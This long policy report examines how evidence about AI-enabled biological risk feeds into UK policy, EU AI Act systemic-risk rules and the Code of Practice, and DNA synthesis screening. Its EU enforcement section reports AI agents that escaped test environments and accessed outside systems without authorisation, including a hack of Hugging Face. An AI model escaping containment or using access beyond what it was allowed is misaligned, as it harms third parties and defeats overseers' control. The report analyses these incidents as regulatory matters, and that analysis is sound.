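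It is hard to tell what the think tanks have changed. The July 2026 progress report does not mention CLTR or the risk index of biological AI tools that CLTR published with RAND Europe, although in the same report the government credits another think tank, the Institute for Government, for research on combining disease models with economic ones. CLTR may still have influenced policy through conversations that nobody would cite. On regulation, the government has gone further than CLTR's paper on biological tools, which advised against writing rules at that stage.

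### From a trends report to a promised law

The clearest case to follow is AISI's trends report, because it appears in a later government document alongside a promise to consider legislation.

The 2023 Biological Security Strategy aims to make the UK resilient by 2030 to biological threats from nature, accidents or attacks. It has 15 intended outcomes, grouped under the headings understand, prevent, detect and respond. The government reported on progress in June 2025 and on 14 July 2026. Most of the 2026 report concerns outbreaks, laboratories, vaccines and farm animals. The main commitments on AI come under an outcome on responsible innovation.

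The government listed the trends report's publication there as an achievement, beside a new fund for engineering biology and updated guidance on research that others could misuse. It said the report had "provided accessible, data-driven insights into the frontier of AI capabilities". This is almost the same wording as AISI's own summary, which said the report "seeks to provide" such insights, but the government presented that aim as a result. It quoted no score and drew no conclusion from the findings, so the citation shows only that officials knew the report existed and were pleased with it.

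The government's commitments for the next 12 months matter more. It promised a second trends report to further assess models' capabilities in biology, and said it would "help inform policy development" on the combination of AI and biology. It also committed to "scope options to legislate" in order to carry out recommendations in the strategy, including measures to "proportionately mitigate dual-use risks from AI-enabled biological capabilities".

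Scoping options means working out what a law could do, and ministers could still decide against a law once officials had finished that work. The promise also came with the phrase "as soon as parliamentary time allows", which governments use when they do not want to give a date. The promise was still a real change, because the government's summary of its commitments under this outcome from a year earlier covered the misuse of sensitive biological data and the screening of DNA orders, with no mention of a law on AI.

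AISI's report came out between the two lists and could have prompted the change. In the same 13 months, however, RAND Europe and CLTR published their index, a new edition of the *International AI Safety Report* came out, and developers kept releasing more capable models. Any of these could have persuaded officials, as could secret intelligence. The government also described the possible law as a way to implement its 2023 strategy, which it had published before AISI existed. The public record shows only that AISI's evidence was available when the government decided to consider legislation.

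The July report raises a similar difficulty when it states that recent advances were "giving greater access to the necessary skills and knowledge" for high-risk research. Published trials support this for knowledge but are much less clear about skills. In the largest trial, novices with AI were no better at completing the laboratory work than those without it. The government gave no source, so readers cannot tell whether it was relying on AISI's unpublished laboratory studies, which seem to point towards more uplift, or thinking of cheaper DNA synthesis and laboratory robots, which it had just discussed, or both.

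### What has happened since July

The government that made these commitments left office within months, and a new one was in place by the autumn. Narayan, who was also a minister in the old government, now sits in the cabinet. In a speech on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) promised to use every power available and to "legislate wherever necessary".

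The measures announced that day had little to do with biology. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) leads with cyber defence, possible changes to a cyber security bill and preparations for incidents involving AI agents. It also confirms that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, and those tests may well cover biology. Two months earlier, *Britain perketat kawalan AI elak senjata biologi* (2026), in the Singaporean newspaper Berita Harian, had reported that the UK was considering a law that might require laboratories to screen customers and their orders for synthetic genetic material.

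| Commitment made in July 2026 | Position by late October 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Publish a second AISI trends report | AISI's website still directed visitors to the first |
| Scope options for a law on AI-enabled biological capabilities | General promise to legislate where necessary; the main new measures concerned cyber security and AI agents |
| Decide whether guidance on DNA screening should become law | Press report in August that the government was considering it |

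None of these commitments is overdue, because the 12 months run until July 2027. The July report described AISI's publication as "annual", so a second edition would be due around December 2026. Until it appears, anyone who wants AISI's overall view of biological capabilities has to use year-old figures, which is a long time at the present rate of progress. AISI will have newer unpublished results, which officials working on a law can presumably see.

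A less obvious risk is that nobody is clearly responsible for the legislation. In July the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology led on this part of the strategy. By October the Cabinet Office was making the main announcements about AI, and it published Narayan's speech jointly with a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. Commitments can lapse in a reorganisation without anyone deciding to drop them. The new government could remove the doubt by stating which minister is scoping the legislation and when the work will finish.

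Narayan's speech offers a clue to its thinking. Narayan said that Parliament's early laws to protect children in mills and factories achieved little because the state could not enforce them, and that in 1833 Britain created a factory inspectorate with just four inspectors. Narayan concluded that a government has to build expert institutions as well as pass laws. The comparison is good, but it also supports the case for legislation, because the inspectors of 1833 had an Act of Parliament to enforce. Without it, they could only have reported what they saw.

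### The AI Biosecurity Lab

The new government's largest step so far is the AI Biosecurity Lab, which it announced on 24 October and calls the world's first organisation dedicated to AI and biosecurity. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), the Lab will begin by using AI to detect biological threats earlier and to speed up the development of vaccines, treatments and other medical countermeasures. It will be an independent non-profit with a scientific advisory committee, but the government has yet to announce the committee's details.

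| Backer | Amount | What it provides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UK government | £100 million | Public funding |
| OpenAI | £100 million | Computing and model credits, with access to its most capable relevant models |
| Anthropic | Up to £100 million | Model credits, access to models and technical support |

Google DeepMind will collaborate on research, and Basecamp Research, a London company that builds AI models for biology, will provide models and expertise. The government has not said how much either contribution is worth.

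The headline figure of "up to £300mn" combines public money with credits from two companies. The Lab can spend the public money on anything it needs, including scientists and equipment, but it can use a company's credits only for that company's services. Credits also usually cost the company less than their stated value. For example, if £1 worth of model use costs a developer 40p to provide, £200 million in credits would cost the two companies £80 million. The credits could still be worth the full £200 million to the Lab, but only if it would otherwise have spent that much on computing rather than on, say, microscopes.

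The Lab is part of a wider National AI Biosecurity Initiative. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) puts the initiative's public cost at £165 million, with the other £65 million going to disease surveillance and countermeasures for the most important pathogens. Four days later, the chancellor, John Healey, presented a Budget with more than £700 million for AI safety and British technology firms (Koopman, *Budget 2026*, 2026). If that total includes the initiative, biosecurity accounts for less than a quarter of it.

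Some of this may continue the previous government's plans. By July, that government had announced £115 million for defences against threats from AI, including defences that use AI to improve biological security. The announcement of the Lab does not mention that money, so it is unclear whether the two sums overlap.

The Cabinet Office said the Lab was needed because capable AI systems create new biological risks and "could lower barriers to harmful activity". It cited no test, trial or risk estimate. The lack of such evidence matters less for the Lab than it would for a new restriction, because faster vaccines and earlier warning are also useful against natural outbreaks, and 2026 had already brought serious outbreaks of Ebola and hantavirus. A minister who thought AI added almost nothing to the risk could still support the Lab, so the £100 million does not show that research has convinced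 ministers the threat from AI is large.

The Lab could produce evidence as well as use it, by helping to fill the gap in laboratory trials that involve trained biologists. Its staff will be skilled scientists using leading models on real biological problems, and they will learn a good deal about where the models help. With only modest extra effort, the Lab could design some of that work to measure how much they help.

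It is unclear whether the Lab would publish findings unwelcome to its backers. Two developers are providing up to two thirds of its initial support by headline value, and it will rely on them for access to the models at the centre of its work. The government says the Lab will have enough autonomy to move quickly, but that does not make it independent of these developers. Philanthropic funding, which the government hopes to attract, would reduce the problem, as would a published agreement that lets the Lab report findings about its backers' models without their approval.

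### What outsiders cannot check

The UK government states in a footnote to its July report that it cannot disclose some work under the strategy for national security reasons. There are likely good reasons for this. A document that revealed which model gave the most dangerous help, or where its safeguards failed, would help an attacker. Intelligence about a suspect would lose its value if the suspect read it.

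Because of secrecy, outsiders cannot tell from the documents published so far whether AISI's unpublished results are more alarming than its published ones or mostly null results that nobody thought worth announcing. They also cannot tell whether ministers read the unpublished results before deciding to consider a law, or whether the commitment came from officials who had seen only the public report. Advisers may also have recommended stronger measures that ministers turned down.

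AISI shares unpublished findings with leading AI companies so that they can fix their models. A developer lobbying against a law could therefore know more about the government's evidence than most of the MPs voting on that law.

Much of the missing information would be safe to publish. An attacker gains nothing from learning how many people took part in AISI's laboratory studies, what share succeeded without AI, or which month ministers received a briefing. With those details, researchers could judge the strength of the evidence, and Parliament could see whether ministers received it before or after the decision.

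Britain already has a model for checking secret evidence. The Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation can see secret material and publishes conclusions about whether the laws are working. A reviewer with similar access could check whether AISI's private results support what ministers say about AI and biology. This could sensibly start with the promised legislation. The government could name the findings that led it to act, or to decide against acting, and the new reviewer could check whether the secret evidence supports them.

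## How does the EU AI Act depend on evidence of biological risk?

The EU can bring a general-purpose model under the strictest part of its AI Act without any evidence about biology, because the main test is how much computing power the developer used to train it. The developer needs biological evidence later, when it has to show that the model's risks are acceptable, and it produces most of that evidence itself. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand this evidence, test models and fine companies through its AI Office. Its first known cases concern AI agents that broke out of test environments rather than biological risk.

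Most of the Act regulates particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. Articles 51 to 56 cover general-purpose models themselves and have applied since August 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, companies have until August 2027 to make models released before then comply. That later deadline applies to OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which came out in the spring of 2025.

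### Computing power as a stand-in for capability

The Act's strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". Its definition, as quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, covers risks that are specific to the most capable models, can spread at scale, and significantly affect the EU through a model's reach or its "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on matters such as public health and security. An epidemic started with AI's help would fit this definition. Because foreseeable effects count, the law can apply before anyone has used AI to start one.

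Article 51 starts with a number. If a developer uses more than 10²⁵ operations (FLOP) to train a model, the Commission presumes that the model has "high impact capabilities" and therefore systemic risk. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, a model with 200 billion parameters and 8.3 trillion tokens would need

6 × (200 × 10⁹) × (8.3 × 10¹²) = 9.96 × 10²⁴ operations

That is just below the threshold. Another 40 billion tokens, about half a per cent more data, would take the model over it. A model half the size would cross it at about 16.7 trillion tokens. The total is cumulative, so a model trained with 8 × 10²⁴ operations at first and another 3 × 10²⁴ later would also exceed the threshold.

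The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) presents the threshold of 10²⁵ operations as a way to capture the most advanced models, though a model does not suddenly become more useful to an attacker at that point. Compute is a practical measure because every company can calculate it in much the same way, even before the model exists. Hannes Snellman's *Art. 52 AI Act*, a law firm's copy of the text, shows that a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. The AI Office may therefore learn about a model months before anyone can test its knowledge of virology.

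A company can contest the presumption. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), the company would have to show that the model's capabilities present no systemic risk. Biological test results could first enter the process at this stage, but a poor score in biology would not be enough alone, because the model might still be dangerous in another field such as cyber security.

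### Where the threshold fails

Article 51 would put two models trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations each in the same class, even if one developer removed virology papers from the training data and the other added thousands of laboratory protocols. The second model might help an attacker far more. The threshold also ignores the computing power that models use while answering, which Bengio and colleagues credit with particularly large gains on complex scientific reasoning.

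A fixed threshold also goes out of date as training budgets grow and methods improve. The independent experts who led the drafting of the Code of Practice's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have systemic risk duties. Their statement, published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, cites estimates that hundreds of models will pass the threshold within a few years.

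The Commission must update the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and it can add benchmarks and other indicators. The threshold was still 10²⁵ in the version dated 27 July 2026 on the European Commission's *Article 51* page.

The drafters also wanted the Commission to apply the duties only to risks specific to the frontier of AI. That would keep the number of companies covered manageable, but it works poorly for biological risk. A model that can guide a novice through dangerous laboratory work can still do so a year later, when ten other models have overtaken it. In its 2024 explanation, the Commission partly answers this objection by saying that society may have adapted to older capabilities by then. For biology, that depends on whether governments have improved measures such as disease surveillance and vaccines.

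Most biological AI tools fall below the threshold, but the type of output a model generates can also exclude it from the rules. The European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act* describes general-purpose models as ones that can generate language and were trained with more than 10²³ operations. Under that description, a genome model that writes only DNA would fall outside the rules however large it was.

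### Designation and alerts from scientists

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Annex XIII lists the criteria, which include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, benchmark results, the tools the model can use and the number of users. The list does not mention biology, but a score on a virology test is a benchmark result, so it could support a designation.

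Under Article 90, a panel of independent scientists can send the Commission a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, a simple majority of the panel has to approve the alert, which must set out the relevant facts and the reasons for it. The Commission can then question the provider, evaluate the model, request changes or designate it as a model with systemic risk. Suspicion is a fairly low standard, so if a published trial showed that a small open-weight model helped novices finish laboratory work, the panel could send an alert without first proving that an attack was likely.

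This arrangement started late. In July 2025, the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts during the year before its own powers began (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*). But it didn't announce the panel's members until 1 June 2026 (European Commission, 2026, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*), so for ten of those twelve months the panel had no members to send an alert.

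The EU's main source of independent scientific advice on general-purpose AI models, the AI Scientific Panel, is only beginning to work on biology. On 23 November 2026, members discussed what their first work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks should cover, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page lists 60 members, appointed for two years, including Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, and the biosecurity researchers Cassidy Nelson and Jassi Pannu. The Commission's summary of the panel's expertise names cyber risks but covers biology only under misuse.

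### Biological risk in the Code of Practice

Article 55 requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate it, including through adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce the risks. The provider must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The article does not specify which biological tests to run or what result would show that a model is too dangerous.

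The voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, supplies much of the missing detail. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the Code's safety chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects leading developers to test and secure their models. The chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk.

CBRN is one of four risks the Code names, along with cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The Code's description of CBRN risk covers both lowering the barriers to an attack and making attacks worse. A company that signs has to assess all four risks for every model the Code covers, even if the company thinks one of them is negligible. For other risks, the company first decides whether they apply.

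For each risk, the company develops scenarios of how harm could happen and gathers evidence from sources other than the model, such as scientific papers, past incidents and experts. It then tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a probability distribution like Righetti's, or just a word such as "moderate". Two companies could therefore describe the same risk as "moderate" when one means a 0.1 per cent chance per year and the other means 5 per cent.

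The Code also encourages companies to develop safeguards that reduce biosecurity risks "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities", and acknowledges that such precise safeguards take more technical effort than blunt ones.

### Risk tiers

A company decides whether a biological risk is acceptable by setting tiers, which are levels of capability that call for progressively stronger safeguards. It must use tiers for the four named risks, though it may choose another method for some other risks. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached.

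Anthropic's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons have this form. Anthropic is uncertain whether Claude Mythos 5.1 has crossed the lower one, which shows how hard it is to make a tier measurable.

The Code addresses this uncertainty by requiring a safety margin. The margin must allow for weak testing methods, errors in similar past assessments, improvements to the model after the assessment and the chance that someone defeats the safeguards. Suppose a company sets a tier at the point where a model helps 10 per cent of novices complete a task, and its trial produces an estimate of 4 per cent, with an uncertainty interval of 1 to 12 per cent. The estimate is below the tier, but the top of the interval is above it. The Code does not specify how wide the margin must be, but a cautious company would add the stronger safeguards.

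The company sets the tiers, chooses the margin and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it decides the risk is unacceptable, it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model, or add safeguards and reassess the risk. METR (2025) published a sample safety policy based mainly on the Code, but warned that it did not believe the policy would reduce risks to acceptable levels. A company can include every required heading in its document and still choose weak content.

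Safeguards might include removing hazardous training data, filtering requests or limiting access to vetted users. The duty to protect a model from theft does not apply to any model less capable than one that people can already download, on the grounds that stealing it would give a thief little extra. As open-weight models improve, this exemption will cover more models, including some with considerable biological knowledge.

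### Tests by companies and outsiders

The Code calls for tests that are at least state of the art. It lists benchmarks, red-teaming and human uplift studies among the possible methods, but does not require an uplift study for biology. A company could therefore meet the Code's terms with written tests alone if it could argue that nothing better was available in time. That argument is plausible because laboratory trials are slow.

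Qualified independent evaluators must normally test the model as well. A company can skip this step if the model is similar to one it has already judged safe, or if it looked for suitable evaluators and found none. The second exception could matter for biological risk, because few organisations have the expertise and security to test for it.

After release, the company must also give some outside researchers free access to the most capable version of the model on the market and to a version with the fewest safeguards, so that refusals do not distort the results. The company may not retaliate against researchers who follow the rules, and it normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 working days.

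Companies present their evidence to the AI Office in a Model Report. It contains all the relevant test results, comparisons with human scores, the reasons for judging the risk acceptable and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer apply. It also compares the model's risk with safeguards in place to its risk when testers draw out its full abilities. A company should normally submit the report by the day of release, but if it is acting in good faith, it may send an interim version and submit the full report up to 15 working days later. A company generally has to update the report every six months for its most capable models.

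The company includes at least five randomly chosen examples of what it asked the model and what the model answered with each set of test results. If an automated marker got 10 per cent of answers wrong, the AI Office would have only a 41 per cent chance of seeing an error among five examples. With 50 examples, the chance would be over 99 per cent. The AI Office can ask for more examples, and it probably should for biology tests.

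The AI Office could also receive redacted biological results. Signatories must send unredacted reports unless national security laws that apply to them require redactions. The leading American developers may have biological results that US law treats as classified, and a government would be most likely to classify the most worrying findings. The Code mentions substitute tests for classified material.

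### Comparison with a model already judged safe

The Code lets a company treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier model whose risks were acceptable, because repeating every biology test for a slightly revised model would waste scarce expertise. Broadly, the new model must score no more than negligibly higher on quick, up-to-date benchmarks. The company must also not foresee any materially different way for the model to cause harm, or know of any other change that would raise the risk.

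This method is weak because many biology benchmarks are saturated, so a company that compared its models on an old one could wrongly conclude that the new model was no more dangerous. That conclusion would also exempt the company from the requirement for outside testing. The other two conditions reduce this risk, but they depend on what the company knows and expects. The AI Office could ask companies to base biological comparisons only on tests on which the best models still score differently.

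### Estimating when a model will reach the next tier

Signatories must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a set of probabilities, and must explain their assumptions. For example, a company might estimate a 20 per cent chance of reaching its next biological tier by mid-2027 and a 70 per cent chance by the end of 2028.

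The estimate is part of the company's safety policy, which the company must reassess at least once a year. The AI Office receives the unredacted policy within five working days of the company adopting or changing it. Because a tier is defined by capability, the estimate is a forecast about a particular skill, which is more useful to a biosecurity official than a forecast of general progress.

Companies may base their estimates on surveys or forecasts they produce together. This could improve small companies' estimates, but would also make companies' estimates less independent of one another. Outsiders may see very little of this material, because companies that follow the Code need to publish only summaries of their policies and reports, and only where necessary.

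### Who signed the Code and what others must show

By February 2026 the Code had 29 signatories, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026). Many signatories do not build models with systemic risk, so the safety chapter does not affect them. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the Code.

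Companies that do not sign the Code have the same duties under Article 55, but must show the Commission that they comply by "alternative adequate means". In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission suggests that non-signatories compare their own measures with the Code's, and warns that they may receive more requests for information. Non-signatories therefore still have to produce evidence about biological risk, but they have more freedom in how they do so.

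Signing the Code of Practice does not prove that a company complies with the AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* reproduces the Code's text, which states that following it is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". A company could run every test it promised and still break the law if it ignored an alarming result.

The AI Office meets the signatories regularly. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that in July 2026 they discussed how information about the real-world use of models could add to pre-release tests. Anthropic's account of scientists who used Claude for worrying biological work is an example of such information. Those cases would probably not have counted as serious incidents under the Act, because its definition generally requires actual harm. A signatory must report a death within ten days of learning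 that its model was involved. There is no such deadline for a foiled plot, but companies must consider near misses when they review their risks.

### How the AI Office gets evidence of its own

Under Article 91, the AI Office can formally request documents and information from a provider. If the answers are not enough to judge whether the provider complies, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself under Article 92.

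The detailed rules in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) give the Commission strong powers. It can ask for a model's weights, its source code and as much access as the company's own employees have. It can also make the company switch off logs that would reveal what the testers did. This is especially useful in biology, where a log of the testers' questions would show the company what the regulator considers most dangerous and let it prepare for the next test. The rules took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

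The Commission can appoint outside experts to run an evaluation, drawing them from a standing list, a contract or the scientific panel. In judging their independence, it must consider any contracts they had with AI companies during at least the previous 12 months. This could be awkward in biology, where few organisations test AI models. For example, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 in April 2026. If it did so under contract to OpenAI, the Commission would have to consider that contract until at least April 2027. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop about the qualifications and independence such evaluators need.

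The AI Office has also sought its own biological expertise. In 2025 it invited bids for six contracts for technical help with AI safety, worth about €9 million in total, including one for modelling and evaluating CBRN risks. This work could give the Commission tests that companies have neither designed nor seen. But the €9 million is only about five times the cost of the 153-person laboratory trial, and it has to cover several kinds of risk.

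The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, has worked mainly on how to classify models. Between September 2024 and June 2025, it ran an international pool of experts who developed methods for deciding which models are general-purpose and which might pose systemic risks. The Commission says this work informed its guidelines. It could also help the Commission add capability tests to the compute threshold, as Article 51 already permits.

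The AI Office needs staff to use its legal powers. Before enforcement began, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety*. The drafters of the Code's safety chapter had called for 100 staff in the safety unit and cited AISI as an example of how to recruit. They also warned that nobody at the AI Office was responsible for monitoring frontier AI. By November 2026 the office was doing at least some of this work, since it presented a review of recent capabilities and incidents to its advisory forum, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

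### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission first used its powers in August 2026. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked leading developers about cyber security, safety and copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, later said the questions covered outside evaluation of models and how companies monitor the use of their models. Answers on either subject could include evidence of biological risk, but the Commission has not published the questions or the answers.

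More specific requests followed in October, after two incidents that summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Euronews first reported the story in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found them insufficient. The scientific panel contributed questions about every case in which a model had broken containment, including whether it affected the EU and what the companies had changed since.

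On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or slip to January. The Commission would confirm only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A fine could reach €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

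The reported investigations concern containment and hacking, and there is no public sign of a case about biology. They could still determine how much biological evidence the AI Office can obtain, because they involve a dispute over whether the Act covers research done before a model's release. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market. Lawyers told reporters in October that this exclusion may protect both companies, since the incidents happened during tests. People familiar with the Commission's thinking say the incidents might instead count as a failure to assess risk properly during internal research.

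One can reasonably argue that the exclusion still covers a test that goes wrong, because it exists to let companies experiment without a regulator checking every step. The opposite case is also reasonable. Signatories of the Code accept that they should assess risks throughout a model's life, including during development, and the exclusion does not cover testing "in real world conditions". Legislators probably meant planned trials by that phrase, but an agent that breaks into another company's computers is acting in the real world.

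Companies do most of their biological testing before release, often on versions with the safeguards removed. If the companies' view prevails, the duty to assess the risk would apply once a model goes on sale, and the AI Office could still demand the results of those tests. It would have much less power over a model that a company kept for its own staff, even if that model could design dangerous organisms. Someone could steal such a model, or an employee could misuse it. If the Commission's reported view prevails, the AI Office could ask for biological evidence while the company could still change how it trained the model.

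### When companies produce the evidence against themselves

The most serious criticism of this system is that the companies it regulates supply most of its evidence. They have a commercial interest in finding that their models are safe enough to sell, and they choose many of the tests. Drug makers also run their own trials, but regulators usually review the trial design beforehand and decide whether the medicine can go on sale. Under the AI Act, the company designs the biological tests, decides what counts as a dangerous result and decides whether to release the model.

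Companies are well placed to do much of the work because they know their models best, can test them months before anyone else, and pay for the testing. A regulator with 40 safety staff could not test every new model across biology, cyber security and two other fields in the weeks before release, so the system depends on the chance that someone will check the companies' work.

| Evidence | Who produces it | How others can check it |
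| --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute | Company | AI Office can request records and designate a model the company failed to report |
| Biological test results | Company, often with outside evaluators | Model Report, examples of answers, tests by researchers after release |
| Tiers and acceptance of risk | Company | AI Office can question the reasons and request changes |
| Date of the next tier | Company | Stated assumptions, then later results |
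| Evaluation under Article 92 | AI Office or experts it appoints | Company can respond before a fine |

Article 101 lets the Commission fine a company for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal request, or for refusing access to a model. In urgent cases, the Commission can also order temporary measures before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. It can do this only if the company appears to have breached the Act and there is a risk of serious damage, for example to health. A credible test showing that a model without adequate safeguards gave novices major help towards a biological weapon could meet that standard, even if no one had been harmed.

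These powers work only if the AI Office knows when to suspect a problem. Employees may be the first to know that their company ignored a worrying biology result. The people who drafted the Code's safety chapter asked for a dedicated channel where employees could report such problems, and the AI Office opened one online in November 2025.

The AI Office still lacks a way to compare one company's biological evidence with another's. Each company chooses its own tests, methods and risk tiers, so a risk that one company calls "moderate" may be unacceptable at another. The Commission could use its existing powers to give the leading models the same private set of biology questions and mark the answers in the same way. The results would show which companies' reports deserve a closer look, though they would not measure uplift.

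## What has the evidence led the UK and the EU to do about synthetic DNA orders?

Neither the UK nor the EU yet legally requires companies to check who is ordering synthetic DNA and what they are ordering. The UK has relied on voluntary guidance since October 2024 and is considering a legal duty. The European Commission proposed one in December 2025, but the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, still have to agree on it. Evidence about AI has played only a modest part in either case. The main arguments for requiring checks are that synthetic DNA has become cheap, a pandemic would be enormously expensive and checking orders costs little.

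### Acting where a design becomes material

Anyone who wants to build a virus from its genetic sequence needs physical DNA or RNA. Laboratories commonly buy it from a company, which receives the sequence as text, builds the molecule and posts it. Some make their own DNA with a machine called a benchtop synthesiser. Synthesis screening means checking the customer and the order before the DNA is made or sent.

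Many experts favour this point of control because it applies however the customer got the sequence. A company that turns down a dangerous order stops the customer whether they used a chatbot, used an open-weight model with no safeguards, or copied the sequence from a public database. Safeguards on a chatbot affect only that chatbot's users, and few biological AI tools have safeguards.

Officials also don't have to settle how much AI helps would-be attackers before they act. Checking DNA orders guards against trained scientists who don't need AI and against careless laboratories, so it is useful even if AI helps only a little. If AI helps a lot, more people will get as far as ordering DNA, and the check becomes more valuable.

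In June 2026, life scientists, technologists, national security experts and former White House officials signed a letter calling for mandatory screening and record-keeping for DNA orders. HEAL Security's *Open Letter* describes the proposal as a rare point of consensus, widely seen as both pro-AI and pro-safety. AI companies have an interest in a rule that regulates DNA suppliers instead of them, but that is not a reason to reject it.

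Screening can stop only attacks that depend on buying or printing DNA. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王方, 2026) reports that Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University calls screening one tool among many and would put more money into vaccines and hospital preparedness. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts predicted that screening and well-protected AI models together would undo most of the added risk from AI.

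### What a supplier checks

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology set out the UK's approach in *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* (2024). The supplier first asks for the customer's name, address and purpose, and for some evidence of a genuine employer or research record. It then compares the order with the sequences of regulated pathogens and toxins.

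A match does not prove bad intent, because vaccine developers order such sequences too. The supplier therefore asks further questions and, for some material, requests proof that the customer has notified the Home Office or holds a licence. If it is still worried, it reports the order to the police. The customer and order checks complement each other, because a customer check will not flag an alarming order from an employee of a respected university, and an order check cannot distinguish a vaccine researcher from an attacker.

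Checks on synthetic DNA orders look for similarities to known threats, but AI can design proteins that look unfamiliar. In 2025 a Microsoft-led study in *Science* found that screening software missed some AI-designed proteins, a gap the researchers and their partners then largely fixed. *It's not safe to leave biosecurity to the honor system*, an opinion article in The Scientist, argues that participation in screening must become mandatory and that the technology must improve.

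Google DeepMind is developing SynthID Bio, which NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes as a proof of concept that watermarks AI-generated proteins without degrading their function. Suppliers could use the watermark to recognise designs from tools that apply it. They could infer very little from a missing watermark, so they would still have to check the sequence.

### The UK moves from guidance towards a law

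People in the UK must notify the Home Office before keeping certain pathogens, or DNA that could produce them, and anyone who develops a biological weapon can go to prison for life. But no equivalent law requires suppliers to check their customers, and DSIT wrote its guidance partly to fill that gap. The guidance covers suppliers, resellers, users and the makers of benchtop DNA synthesisers. DSIT cited AI as only one of several developments that might add to the risk, alongside easier access to synthetic DNA and more widespread expertise. Suppliers that follow the guidance should say so on their websites, but there is no penalty for ignoring it.

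In its July 2026 progress report, the UK government said it had surveyed stakeholders on uptake of its voluntary approach to screening and would use the findings to update that approach. It gave no results. The results matter a good deal to the case for a law. If nearly every supplier already screens, a legal duty would mostly add enforcement and bring in the few that don't, but if half of them don't screen, the voluntary approach has failed. The government could safely publish an overall percentage, because that would not identify the suppliers that skip the checks.

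In December 2025 the think tank CLTR published a cost-benefit analysis of screening for the UK, and a peer asked the government for its view. In a reply republished in Parallel Parliament's *Genetics* (2026), Lord Vallance said that DSIT had invited CLTR to present the analysis in January to officials and members of the Responsible Innovation Advisory Panel, to which CLTR belongs. He said DSIT was still monitoring uptake of the guidance, but did not say whether the department agreed with the analysis.

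Six months after that presentation, the government promised to decide within a year whether to put the guidance on a statutory footing. The public record therefore includes a specific study, a dated briefing and a later commitment on the same subject, which is more than it includes for any AI test result. This doesn't prove that the study led to the commitment, because officials had been working on screening since before the guidance came out and may have been heading towards a law anyway.

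In August, soon after the change of prime minister, a Bloomberg article republished in The Star as *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026) reported that ministers were considering new biological weapons legislation. One option was to amend existing laws so that DNA makers would have to verify that their customers were legitimate and report worrying orders to the authorities. Ministers were also considering whether to intervene in partnerships between AI companies and academic institutions that hold large collections of genome data.

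All of this came from unnamed people familiar with the plans. A government spokesperson did not confirm any of it, but said that officials were weighing "what more may be needed" and that the UK had been the second country to publish screening guidance. The article presents the plan as regulation of AI in gene synthesis, but the duty it describes would presumably apply to an order whether or not AI was involved.

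The Cabinet Office did not mention a screening duty when it announced the AI Biosecurity Lab in October. The Lab's first projects are meant to help once a threat exists, whereas screening is meant to stop one from being built.

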